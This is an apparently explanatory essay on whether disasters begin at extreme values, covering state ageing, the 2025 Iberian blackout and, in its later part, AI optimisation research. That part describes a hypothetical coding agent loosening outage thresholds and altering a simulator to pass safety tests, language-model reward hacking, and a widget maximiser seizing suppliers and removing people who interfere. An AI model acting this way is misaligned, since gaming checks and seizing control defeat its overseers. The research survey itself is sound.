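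V-Dem reports that, with the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy has returned to its earlier level after a decline lasting more than a decade. This partly reflects how researchers count recoveries. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) includes only recoveries that closely follow a decline and are clearly connected to it. Chile became a democracy again in 1990, nearly 17 years after its coup, so a long dictatorship doesn't rule out a return. Early recoveries may not last either. Of the countries that lost and regained democracy since 1994, nearly 90% failed to hold the level they had regained for five years.

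### Do states become fragile with age?

All of these studies cover at most two centuries. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) covers several thousand years of premodern history and examines whether a state's risk of ending depends on how long it has existed. It uses survival analysis, the method epidemiologists use to study how the risk of death changes with age.

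If a state's age did not affect its risk of ending, the same proportion of surviving states would end each year. At 0.5% a year, for example, 39% would end within a century. An earlier study of 42 ancient empires found a constant risk of this kind. Scheffer and colleagues found instead that the risk rose steeply over about the first two centuries of a state's existence and then levelled off.

If they are right, a drought that a young state would survive could destroy an old one, so conditions in the year of a collapse need not be extreme. Timothy Kohler, an archaeologist and co-author, said in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and catastrophes are often "just triggers that are effective, or not", depending on a society's internal condition. The researchers' diagram, reproduced in *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests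 analysis* (2023), shows that even a moderate disturbance can tip an ageing society into a different condition. But the diagram is only conceptual. The analysis uses the dates when states began and ended, not the size of the shocks, so it can't show whether those shocks were moderate.

Extreme old age is also a weak predictor of a state's end, because the risk stops rising. If the yearly risk climbs steadily from zero to 0.8% at age 200 and then stays there, the average state would last about 214 years, and the oldest 5% of state-years would contain only 8 or 9% of the endings.

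The ageing effect may come from gaps in the records. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, points out that a state that lasted only a few years may have left no trace, or historians may have classed it as an uprising. One of the two databases mostly samples the past every 100 years, so it can easily miss a short-lived state. Suppose the true risk is constant at 0.5% a year, but a state has only a 39% chance of getting into the database if it lasted 50 years and a 95% chance if it lasted 300. The most common recorded lifespan would then be about 110 years, and young states would look safer than they were. Wand fitted a model of this kind to both databases. It did essentially as well as the ageing model on the larger one and slightly worse on the other. Wand doesn't claim to have refuted the ageing effect, but the data can't yet rule out the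 simpler explanation that the risk is constant and short-lived states are missing from the records.

Other data suggest the pattern isn't universal. *Cliophysics*, a study of modern African regimes, found that in some countries the risk started high, fell, and then rose again as the regime aged.

It is also unclear how many of the premodern endings were collapses. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp (2024) explains that an end date can mark the breakdown of a whole society, but also a change of political form or a coup. Rome's move from republic to empire and the replacement of one Chinese dynasty with another by a coup both count as endings, though peasants might hardly have noticed some of these changes.

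The number of states makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The MOROS sample has 324 states and the second database, Seshat, has 291, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). Kemp compiled MOROS partly from Seshat, so some states appear in both, and agreement between the two databases is weak confirmation. The states within each database are not independent either. A single conqueror can end several states and found another, and a network of Bronze Age states collapsed within a few decades around 1177 BC.

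## When ordinary conditions end in disaster, was another variable extreme?

Several of the disasters described so far began under ordinary conditions. The *Schenectady* broke at its dock in still water, and Mexico defaulted in 1982 with an unremarkable level of debt. Someone who believes irreversible changes cluster at extremes can reply that another, unwatched variable was extreme. For the ship, it may have been the quality of a weld. This reply is sometimes right, but people can make it after any disaster, so it needs a test.

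The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is a good test case because investigators have reconstructed much of it to the millisecond. In this section, a change counts as irreversible if people can't undo it within an hour of conditions returning to normal. That is a far weaker standard than in earlier sections, but the blackout meets it, since full restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. "Extreme" still means the 5% of a variable's past values at the dangerous end.

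### A typical spring day

ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. The panel described a typical spring day, mild and mostly sunny, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *ENTSO-E publishes final report on 2025 Spain, Portugal blackout* (2026). Solar output was similar to that of previous days, and wind output varied more but stayed within its recent range. Spanish demand was about 28 gigawatts, compared with a peak of 45, according to EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry.

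*The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) reports that wind and solar plants were producing about 70% of Spain's electricity at the time. That was not a record, according to *Spain demand for electricity falls by 2.1 per cent in April* (2025) from the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, which dates the month's record renewable share to 16 April and its record solar share to 21 April.

The grid collapsed because its voltage rose too high. Europe's main transmission lines run at about 400 kilovolts (kV). Portugal allows up to 420 kV and Spain up to 435 kV. The table combines the panel's timeline, from ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) and Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, with voltages from Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025).

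| Time | Voltage on Spain's 400 kV lines | Events |
|---|---|---|
| About 10:30 | Briefly approaches 435 kV in one area | First large swings in voltage |
| 11:04–11:09 | Rises about 30 kV at some substations | Two railway connections trip (disconnect automatically) |
| 12:03–12:08 | 375–410 kV | Power and voltage oscillate; operators intervene |
| 12:19–12:22 | 375–412 kV | A second oscillation; operators intervene again |
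| 12:32:00 | Below 420 kV | No notable oscillation, but voltage starts to climb |
| 12:32:57 | 417.9 kV at the substation concerned | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off 355 megawatts (MW) |
| 12:33:16 | About 430–435 kV near Badajoz | Plants producing 727 MW trip |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Passes 435 kV | Plants producing another 928 MW trip |
| 12:33:19–12:33:21 | Rises sharply in the south | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the European grid, and their lines to France disconnect |
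| 12:33:24 | Collapses | Total blackout |

The voltage was therefore within Spain's limits until the cascade was under way. It then stayed more than 10% above its nominal value for only 16 seconds. European reporting rules count an overvoltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds, so the collapse included no official overvoltage violation in Spain, according to *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026), which reprints part of the panel's final report.

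On 22 April, six days before the blackout, the voltage in south-western Spain went above 440 kV. Some grid users lost their connection, but no blackout followed. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, compares the two days. A warning system that monitored only voltage levels would have given a stronger warning on 22 April than in the minute before the blackout began.

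At least one other variable was extreme, though. Large conventional power stations provided most of Spain's voltage control, and EPRI reports that fewer of them were doing so than at any other time recorded in 2025. Even if the comparison covers only the 118 days up to the blackout, the day was in the lowest 1%. The operators knew the number was low. A plant in the south had become unavailable the evening before, and Red Eléctrica had judged that it didn't need a replacement during the day. Ten such plants were running, so the count may have been only one or two below the next lowest.

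### Where an extreme can hide

An extreme can go unnoticed when it is in a variable that nobody measures, a rate of change, accumulated damage, or a combination of ordinary values. The blackout has a possible example of each.

The Granada transformer connected a 400 kV line to a 220 kV network of solar and wind plants. The voltage was normal on the 400 kV side but too high on the 220 kV side, where the safety relay tripped. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, note that control rooms generally don't monitor the voltage these relays respond to. Similarly, a density scan can miss the microstructure that makes a bone weak.

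The voltage also rose unusually fast. EPRI found increases of more than 15 kV in 30 seconds, compared with about 20 kV in just under two minutes on 22 April. Transformers can adjust to a rising voltage, but they typically wait 10 to 60 seconds before their first adjustment. A slow rise to 418 kV might have been harmless, so the trip resembles rate-induced tipping.

The grid's margin had shrunk over the previous half hour, though no part of it had been wearing out like fatigued metal. Operators calmed the oscillations by reconnecting ten lines, cutting exports and switching off some reactors, which are coils that lower the voltage. These steps also pushed the voltage up. By 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and switching on the rest by hand would have taken too long. None of the operators' actions was extreme; EPRI counts more than a hundred manual switching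 actions that morning.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) attributes the blackout to several factors that made one another worse. Most involve reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it. Spain's solar and wind plants absorbed it in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. When one plant automatically disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose at neighbouring plants and some of them disconnected too. The automatic defence against a power shortage then cut off customers, which removed more equipment that had been holding the voltage down.

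### Two ordinary values can make an extreme pair

A combination of values can be extreme even when each value alone is not. In an invented example, the voltages at two neighbouring substations follow bell curves and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. One day, the first is 1.5 standard deviations above its average and the second is 1.5 below. Each voltage is at least that far from its average in that direction about 7% of the time, so neither is extreme by the 5% cut-off.

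The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the pair is, taking the correlation into account. For two variables *x* and *y*, in standard deviations from their averages, with correlation ρ, it is

> D = √[(x² − 2ρxy + y²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)]

With *x* = 1.5, *y* = −1.5 and ρ = 0.9, the distance is √(8.55 ÷ 0.19), or about 6.7. It is this large because the two voltages normally stay close together. The gap between them has a standard deviation of only 0.45, so a gap of 3 is 6.7 standard deviations. A pair at least this far from the average would occur about once in 6 billion observations. If both voltages were 1.5 above average, the distance would be only 1.5, and about 31% of observations would be at least that far out.

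So the defence of clustering is sometimes correct, and someone who checked each variable separately would miss the extreme combination. But the result depends heavily on the correlation: if it is really 0.8, the distance falls to 4.7 and the odds to about 1 in 77,000. A large distance also means only that a pair of voltages is unusual, and an unusual pair may not be dangerous. If the equipment fails when both voltages are high, the dangerous pair is the more common one, because the voltages tend to rise together.

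A reliable calculation for the blackout would need long, simultaneous records of all the relevant variables. EPRI notes that many of the devices that tripped early on had no high-resolution measurements even for the event.

### What would count against the claim?

Since the blackout, the power companies and Red Eléctrica have named different extremes. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports that the head of the power companies' association blames Red Eléctrica for running the grid with the year's lowest level of conventional generation. Red Eléctrica's account lists 18 circumstances, many of them failures by power plants to absorb enough reactive power or to stay connected. Both sides cite real problems, but both also have an interest in the answer.

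We should expect to find an extreme variable even if extremes had nothing to do with the blackout. Suppose investigators look at 20 independent variables, each of which is extreme 5% of the time. At least one will be extreme on 64% of ordinary days. Even with 14 variables, this would happen on just over half of days, so most disasters would "begin at an extreme" by chance, and the strong sense of clustering would hold for any kind of event.

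The claim can be tested only if its supporters choose the variables, combinations and cut-offs before they look at the disasters, and set the cut-offs so that the whole list flags only 5% of ordinary time. With 20 independent variables, each could count as extreme only about one day a year. The weak version of the claim fails if no more than 5% of disasters begin in the flagged time, and the strong version fails if no more than half do.

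Specific explanations can also be wrong. After the blackout, many people suspected low inertia, meaning too few heavy spinning generators to resist sudden changes in frequency. The panel tested this and found that much higher inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026).

Under this kind of test, the voltage level before the first large trip is evidence against clustering and the number of conventional plants is evidence for it, but one blackout can't settle the matter. Some of the causes can't be tested this way because they never varied. Spain's solar and wind plants had not responded to changes in voltage for years, operators had always switched the reactors by hand, and the limit of 435 kV had long left little room below the level at which plants trip. These conditions were unusual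 only compared with other countries. In Portugal, solar and wind plants above 1 MW help control the voltage, and Bialek notes that Portugal had no voltage problem until the collapse in Spain brought down its grid.

Albustami and Taha argue that the weaknesses behind the blackout were visible, though they accept that nobody could have predicted its exact course. Their method estimates whether each possible event would push any relay voltage above its trip setting before the controls could respond. In simulations of four test grids, it flagged all 55 events that led to further trips and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 130. It was less selective in a larger simulated grid stressed like Spain's, where it flagged the drop in output that caused the collapse but also 45 of the 73 other events.

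This is good evidence that investigators can name a hidden variable in advance. However, the method measures how close a relay is to tripping, not how far it is from its usual condition. A relay that always operates near its limit would be at risk of tripping every day, even though its condition would never be extreme by its own usual standard.

### How far is far?

Whether a value is extreme also depends on the period it is compared with. A 70% share for wind and solar was ordinary in April 2025. But Bialek recalls that around 2010, power engineers generally agreed that a grid could not take more than about 20 to 25% without serious problems.

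Whether a value looks extreme also depends on the scale. Suppose the natural logarithm of a fish stock follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the median stock is 1 million tonnes. In tonnes, the stock then has a mean of about 1.65 million and a standard deviation of about 2.16 million. A stock of 10 million is 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, but a stock of 100,000 is only 0.7 below it. On the logarithmic scale, both are 2.3 standard deviations from the mean. A fall to a tenth of the median would therefore not look extreme if measured in tonnes.

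Ranking the values avoids this problem for a single variable, because taking logarithms doesn't change which 5% of values are lowest. Ranking doesn't help with the Mahalanobis distance, which combines distances in standard deviations and so depends on whether each variable is on a linear or logarithmic scale.

Adding more variables makes a state's total distance from the average less informative. With 100 independent variables, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance from the average state has a mean of 100. A typical state is therefore about 10 units away, and 95% of states are between 8.6 and 11.4 units away, so practically no state is close to average in every variable.

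Suppose one variable is 5 standard deviations from its mean, which would happen about once in 1.7 million observations, while the other 99 are typical. The total distance is √(99 + 25), or about 11.14. This state would count as ordinary, because the outermost 5% of states begins at 11.15. Watching only the total distance can therefore miss a large change in the variable that matters, although watching each variable separately produces too many false alarms.

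### Sandpiles and power grids

In some systems, a small trigger can start an event of any size, so a disaster may happen without any variable being extreme. In 1987 the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld described a model that works like a sandpile. Grains land one at a time on random squares of a board. When a square has four grains, it topples and sends one to each neighbouring square, which may topple in turn. Grains that fall off the edge are lost.

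The pile builds up until each new grain may do nothing or may start an avalanche across the whole board. Bak and his colleagues called this self-organised criticality, because the pile reaches that state without anyone adjusting it. On a large board, about 45% of squares then hold three grains, one short of toppling. Three is also the most common number, so the most dangerous value for a square is an ordinary one. The trigger is always a single grain, and the size of the avalanche depends on how the loaded squares happen to connect. (One could define a variable as "the size of the avalanche the next grain would cause". It would be extreme before every large avalanche, but only because it is another name for the outcome.)

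Benjamin Carreras, Ian Dobson and colleagues proposed that power grids behave in a similar way. Rising demand uses up the lines' spare capacity, and engineers add capacity where lines have failed, so the grid stays near the point where failures spread. In 2004 the researchers reported that 15 years of North American blackouts were consistent with this. Large blackouts were much more common than they would be under a bell curve, and blackout sizes roughly followed a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size makes an event rarer by the same factor. The sizes of sandpile avalanches follow a similar pattern.

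But other mechanisms also produce power laws. In 2020 Tommaso Nesti, Fiona Sloothaak and Bert Zwart argued that blackout sizes follow a power law because city sizes do, and a failure that cuts off a city is as large as the city. Blackout sizes may not even follow a power law. In 2009 Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman examined data on American blackouts and could not distinguish a power law from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve.

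Paul Hines and colleagues found that large American blackouts were more frequent at hours of peak demand and in late summer and midwinter, which supports clustering at extremes. But they also found that the risk of blackouts unrelated to storms was nearly constant through the year, which is closer to what we would expect from the sandpile model.

The Iberian blackout resembled an avalanche in that it followed a small disturbance. The grid collapsed 27 seconds after the Granada trip, which removed about 1% of Spain's generation. EPRI notes that the grid had enough reserve to replace nearly six times as much. According to Digital Substation, calculations that morning had shown that the grid could survive the loss of any single component.

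The comparison is poor in other respects. Every square of the sandpile follows the same rule, whereas Spanish plants tripped and Portuguese ones at first did not. How plants respond to voltage also makes a large difference. In three of the test grids that Albustami and Taha simulated, the worst cascades tripped 11, 4 and 17 plants, but the same events tripped 2, 0 and 1 when the plants controlled their own voltage.

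A study in the journal *Joule* simulated billions of possible triggers and found that Europe's grid could become more prone to blackouts as it approaches zero carbon emissions. SMC España's *La transición hacia las energías limpias en Europa podría aumentar el riesgo* (2026) reports that spending about 2% more on the power system each year could reduce the risk. If engineers can keep cascades small at that cost, a grid need not remain near a critical point. But Carreras and Dobson's theory suggests that the gain may not last, because operators may use the new margin to carry more power.

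## Does optimisation push variables to extremes?

Operators who use a grid's new margin to carry more power are optimising. They increase the power delivered, which they measure, and reduce the spare capacity, which they watch less closely. Russell (2014) warned in *Of myths and moonshine* that an AI system optimising an objective that depends on only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". People who care about one of those variables may hate the result, which Russell compared to King Midas getting exactly what he asked for.

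If Russell is right, the record of past disasters is a poor guide to what an optimiser would cause, because the optimiser would change how much time variables spend at extremes. Here, a value is extreme if it falls in the outermost 5% of the variable's record before the optimiser started. Otherwise, any value would become ordinary once the optimiser had held the variable there for long enough. Most of the work below measures where variables end up and how much harm follows, not whether anyone could undo the harm.

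### Why the best point is at a corner

Suppose an AI system divides 100 units of water a day between farms, towns and the river the water comes from. Farms can take up to 70 units and towns up to 60. The designers value each unit at 3 points for farms and 2 for towns, and they forget to give any points for water left in the river. With *f* for farms and *t* for towns, the system's problem is

> maximise 3f + 2t, with f between 0 and 70, t between 0 and 60, and f + t at most 100

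On a graph of *f* against *t*, the allowed region has five corners.

| Farms | Towns | River | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 70 | 0 | 30 | 210 |
| 70 | 30 | 0 | 270 |
| 40 | 60 | 0 | 240 |
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 120 |

The best plan gives the farms all the water they can take and leaves the river dry. No point inside the region can beat the best corner, because the score is linear. From any point inside, moving in some direction raises the score at a constant rate until the system reaches a limit. The system can then move along that limit, without lowering the score, until it reaches another.

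Some variables can end between their own limits, as the towns do with 30 units, between 0 and 60. At any corner, the number of such variables can't exceed the number of shared limits, such as the total water supply. With 100 variables and ten shared limits, at least 90 would be at their own limits.

A limit may also be an ordinary value. If a law required 40 units to stay in the river, and the river had often carried 40, the system would leave the river at an ordinary level. But the best plan would then give 60 units to the farms and none to the towns. Protecting one variable would have pushed another to zero, even though the designers gave points for the towns' water.

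### Objectives that have had enough

Economists usually assume diminishing returns, meaning that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Suppose the score is √*f* + √*t*. The best plan now gives 50 units each to farms and towns, so neither is at its limit. It still leaves the river dry, because giving farms or towns more water always raises the score. If the score also included √*r*, where *r* is the water left in the river, the best plan would give farms, towns and the river about 33 units each.

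A river can also survive without being scored if, beyond some point, more water would harm the farms and towns. If there are 100 units of water, and more than 40 would rot the crops and more than 30 would flood the towns, the system gives the farms 40 and the towns 30, which leaves 30 in the river.

Russell wrote "often", and how often depends on how many real objectives have such a point. *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, part of an online supplement to a 2025 book on AI risk, claims that results like the one for linear problems tend to hold in practice because many real problems resemble linear ones, but it doesn't give a count. It also argues that a superintelligent AI would have so many new options that practically every choice would be extreme by our standards, as most modern food would be to our ancestors. In the water example, that would be like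 building bigger canals, which moves the corners further out.

A real system also can't move directly to the best combination of extreme values. It has to pass through other states on the way, and it may be unclear which of them it can leave again. A careful optimiser therefore has a reason to avoid irreversible steps that could lower its own score, but not those that only harm things the score doesn't count, such as fish.

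### A proof, and what it assumes

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of Russell's claim that doesn't need a linear score. In their model, the world has several attributes, and a person always prefers more of each. All the attributes draw on limited resources, and each has a floor below which it can't fall. A robot gets an objective that covers only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world to score higher on that objective, with no score at which it stops.

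They show that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its minimum. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

Ending at the floor may be harmless if the floor is high. A further theorem assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If the floor of at least one missing attribute is then low enough, the robot ends up with an outcome worse than any given one the person names.

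Their example is a content recommendation system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. If the system is rewarded only for revenue and engagement and raises them together, the total climbs to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to about 14 as diversity and well-being drop to zero. Designers who checked the results halfway would have concluded that the objective worked.

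Every change in this model can be reversed, because the states the robot can reach don't depend on what it has done before. A better objective could always restore a lost attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. In the first, a person regularly updates the objective to cover whatever matters most at the time. They prove that this works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the updates. In a lake or a fishery with a tipping point, an update might come too late. The second remedy is to hold constant every attribute missing from the objective, which they accept is hard without a complete list.

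*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a capable enough system that maximises a fixed objective over outcomes will cause a catastrophe, though random behaviour would be safe. In one example, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, and it changes the simulator to keep passing the tests. The outage count stays low until there is a catastrophic blackout.

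Their theorem gives the minimum information about human preferences that a safe objective must contain. In the simplest version, suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, any particular outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and the designers want a safe result at least half the time. The objective must then contain at least about 4 million bits. Designers could easily supply that much, which is only half a megabyte. But Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is astronomically larger, because an outcome is a whole future history and any particular history is very unlikely to be attainable. The requirement also depends heavily on how well a system can generalise from one outcome to similar ones. The basic theorem assumes it can't, and an extended version allows it to generalise only within fixed groups of outcomes.

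They also prove that, under mild conditions, limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount can make even a poor objective useful.

### When a good measure stops working

An objective can also fail if it matches what people want only within the range where they checked it. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) lists four ways this happens. In one of them, extremal Goodhart, selecting for very high values of the measure leads to conditions where its relationship with the goal no longer holds.

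Sometimes the designers' model was too simple. Suppose the true benefit of a treatment is *x* − *x*²/100, where *x* is the dose, and people have only tried doses up to 5. In that range, the simple rule "benefit equals dose" is off by at most about 5%. If an optimiser uses this rule to set the dose to 100, the predicted benefit is 100 but the true benefit is zero, and at 150 the treatment does serious harm.

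Sometimes the world, or the instrument measuring it, works differently at the extreme. A lake, for example, behaves differently beyond a tipping point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit, so its readings no longer predict damage in the usual way. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that typical outputs avoid the problem, and that optimising too hard takes a system out of the typical range.

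The harm from optimising an imperfect measure depends on how large its rare errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus an error. If the goal and the error follow bell curves of the same width, options that score 4 points above average on the measure are typically 2 points above average on the goal, so optimising the measure still helps. If the errors have much heavier tails than the goal, the top scores come mostly from huge errors, and a higher score can go with a worse result. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes an intermediate case, in which further optimisation stops helping but does no harm.

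### Tests on current models

These arguments are mostly theoretical, and several predate today's AI systems. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reported early experiments on language models but warned against extrapolating the results, because the models were too weak to manipulate a measure deliberately. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that high reward indicates real quality early in training, but becomes unreliable once a model produces outputs unlike those the reward was based on.

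In *Better Call Reward* (2026), training a legal reasoning model on a reward for surface features, such as citations and legal jargon, pushed variables to extremes. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while a separate measure of true performance stayed near zero. Citations and jargon were almost absent before training, but after it, some answers contained many. A score that mostly reflects length also clustered near 1.

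The variables that moved were in the reward, though. True performance, which the reward left out, didn't collapse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem predicts a collapse only when true performance and the rewarded variables compete for a limited resource, and a model can probably add jargon to an answer without making its reasoning worse.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic search that repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions to make its answers agree better with an AI judge. Because of a reversed label, the judge counted it as a mistake when the agent correctly flagged missing tax clauses. In a single evaluation, this fault would have produced one wrong number, but the search optimised against it and deleted the tax-compliance rules from the instructions. This improved the agent's score while making it worse at its job.

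Both experiments support the mechanism, but neither shows an AI system pushing a physical or social variable to an extreme. The damage was also reversible, because anyone could paste the tax rules back in.

### The same risks with different exposure

Suppose an optimiser controls the attic temperature in the pipes example and keeps it extreme on more than the original 5% of nights. Extreme nights are still ten times as dangerous as moderate ones, and the risk on each kind of night is unchanged.

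| Share of nights at extremes | Bursts on moderate nights | Bursts on extreme nights | Share of bursts at extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 9% | 91 | 90 | 50% |
| 20% | 80 | 200 | 71% |
| 50% | 50 | 500 | 91% |
| 90% | 10 | 900 | 99% |

Over 100,000 nights, the number of bursts rises from 145 to 550 if half the nights are at extremes. A much smaller shift by the optimiser would change the answer, because extremes produce half of the bursts once they make up about one night in eleven.

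We can apply the same calculation to real data from the 13 countries that Gasparrini and colleagues studied. There, the hottest and coldest 5% of days were 2.4 times as deadly as other days and accounted for about 11% of temperature-related deaths. If half of all days were that extreme and still 2.4 times as deadly, they would account for about 71%.

So a finding that most past disasters began in moderate conditions doesn't show whether most of an optimiser's disasters would. The 50% is invented, and nobody has measured how much of the time a capable AI system would keep important variables at extremes. The risk rates might change too. People who lived with constant heat would adapt to some extent, which would lower the risk. But an optimiser might push a variable far beyond anything in the record, where the old risk rate for "extreme" values would be much too low.

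### Harm that looks unusually normal

An optimiser could also do harm by making a variable less extreme. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines a system that makes widgets. If its goal is to make as many as possible, it gains by taking over the world's widget industry and then everything else. A target of 15 widgets seems much safer, because an efficient factory could meet it. Suppose the system loses points equal to the square of its distance from 15. Its expected score is then

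> −(variance of output) − (average output − 15)²

Once average output is 15, the only way to score higher is to reduce the variance. A standard deviation of 2 gives an expected loss of 4 points, and cutting it to 0.1 reduces the expected loss to 0.01. To do that, the system might build spare factories, seize control of its suppliers and remove anyone who could interfere.

An alarm set to sound when output entered the outermost 5% of its old range would never go off, because output would stay close to 15. The variance would be extremely low, but few people would think to watch for unusually steady production as a warning sign.

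This system has much less to gain than one that maximises output. Perfect control is worth only 4 points, so a penalty of more than 4 points for seizing the suppliers would deter it. Without such a penalty, a maximiser would seize them for even a tiny gain.

### Aiming for a range

Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, argues in *My lab's small AI safety agenda* that no powerful AI should optimise any objective. He reasons that a powerful AI optimising an objective even slightly different from human welfare could produce a terrible world, and that people have failed for centuries to agree on what welfare is.

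*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for such an agent. The user specifies a range of acceptable results, called an aspiration, such as buying ten apples or oranges for at most €1 each. Before acting, the agent works out which expected results it can reach from each situation. At each step it chooses actions, at random if necessary, so that the expected result stays within the range. After seeing what happens, it adjusts the aspiration for the remaining steps. For example, if one action yields 10 widgets and another yields 30, the agent can average 15 by choosing the first with a probability of three-quarters and the second otherwise.

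The algorithm guarantees that the expected result is in the range, as long as the user's request is feasible and the agent's model of the world is correct. It also removes the incentive in Armstrong's example, because steadier output doesn't bring the expected result any closer to the range. But a guarantee about averages permits some alarming gambles. A 0.15% chance of 10,000 widgets and otherwise none also averages 15. Many different plans can meet the same aspiration, so Dima and colleagues propose using that freedom to choose more cautious ones by separate safety criteria. (Quantilisers, which choose at random among fairly good actions, are another attempt to avoid maximising.)

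Some commenters on Heitzig's agenda doubted that maximisation is the real problem. One argued that any highly competent agent with the wrong goals is dangerous, whether or not it maximises. A world that is one-tenth paperclips and nine-tenths other things nobody wants is no better than one made entirely of paperclips. An agent that only had to make a billion paperclips might still get rid of humanity to improve its odds of success.

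Heitzig answered that people might survive an agent that turned a tenth of the world into paperclips, and that some mismatch of goals is unavoidable because people's goals conflict. The user can stop an agent from maximising its odds of success by asking for a probability well below 100%. Heitzig hadn't seen a formal argument that a non-maximising agent would be just as likely to seek power, but agreed that avoiding maximisation isn't enough to make AI safe.

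The water example supports both sides. An agent whose aspiration is 40 units for the farms and 30 for the towns has no reason to drain the river for one more unit. But it also has no reason to leave the other 30 units in the river, and if it finds another use for them, the river will run dry even though the aspiration is fully met.

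## How do impact penalties measure distance from the status quo?

An impact penalty should protect the river in the water example even if the designers forget to mention it. Most proposals have the form

> reward for the task − λ × distance from the baseline

where λ (lambda) sets how much task reward the agent should give up to avoid disturbing things. Researchers have measured the distance in three ways: by how much of the world has changed, by which options the agent has closed off, and by how unusual its behaviour is.

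### Changes to the world

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) proposed describing the world with millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The variables don't need to matter to anyone, but the hope is that an AI couldn't do anything drastic without disturbing some of them.

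The baseline is a world in which the AI never came on. To make that a real possibility, the signal that switches it on passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then compares its predictions for the two cases. If *V* is a complete list of values for the variables, the penalty is

> R = the largest difference, over all possible lists V, between P(V if the AI is on) and P(V if it is off)

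An impact penalty that compares probabilities doesn't penalize the AI for unpredictable consequences. Suppose the AI serves apricots for breakfast to a capricious voter, who then decides a very close election. The effect is large, but the AI couldn't have foreseen it, so its predictions are nearly the same whether or not it serves the apricots.

Taken literally, the formula gives very small penalties, even for large changes. Suppose there are 30 independent yes-or-no variables, each equally likely to be yes or no. There are then about a billion possible lists, each with a probability of about one in a billion. If the AI makes one variable certain, such as whether the river is dry, no list's probability changes by more than about one in a billion. Even if it fixes 20 of the 30, *R* is only about 0.001. Adding up the differences over all the lists and halving the total would instead give 0.5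 for the dry river alone. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that softer versions of the formula could work.

The size of an impact penalty also depends on which variables it measures. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth, which will significantly change the planets' orbits within a billion years. A penalty based on displaced mass would be far larger for this than for killing everyone on Earth. Somebody therefore has to choose variables that reflect what people care about, which is part of the work the penalty was supposed to save.

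Setting λ is difficult too. Designers could start with a λ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a single reduction might take the AI straight from inaction to danger. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, add that better prediction can make the problem worse. In a chaotic world, an AI that can foresee how its every movement will alter the weather will find that all its actions have a large impact.

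A penalty on distance from the status quo doesn't distinguish permanent changes from temporary ones. An AI receives the same penalty for rearranging furniture as for destroying it if the same variables change by the same amount. The penalty is a good substitute for one on irreversible changes only if those changes usually happen far from the status quo.

### Lost options

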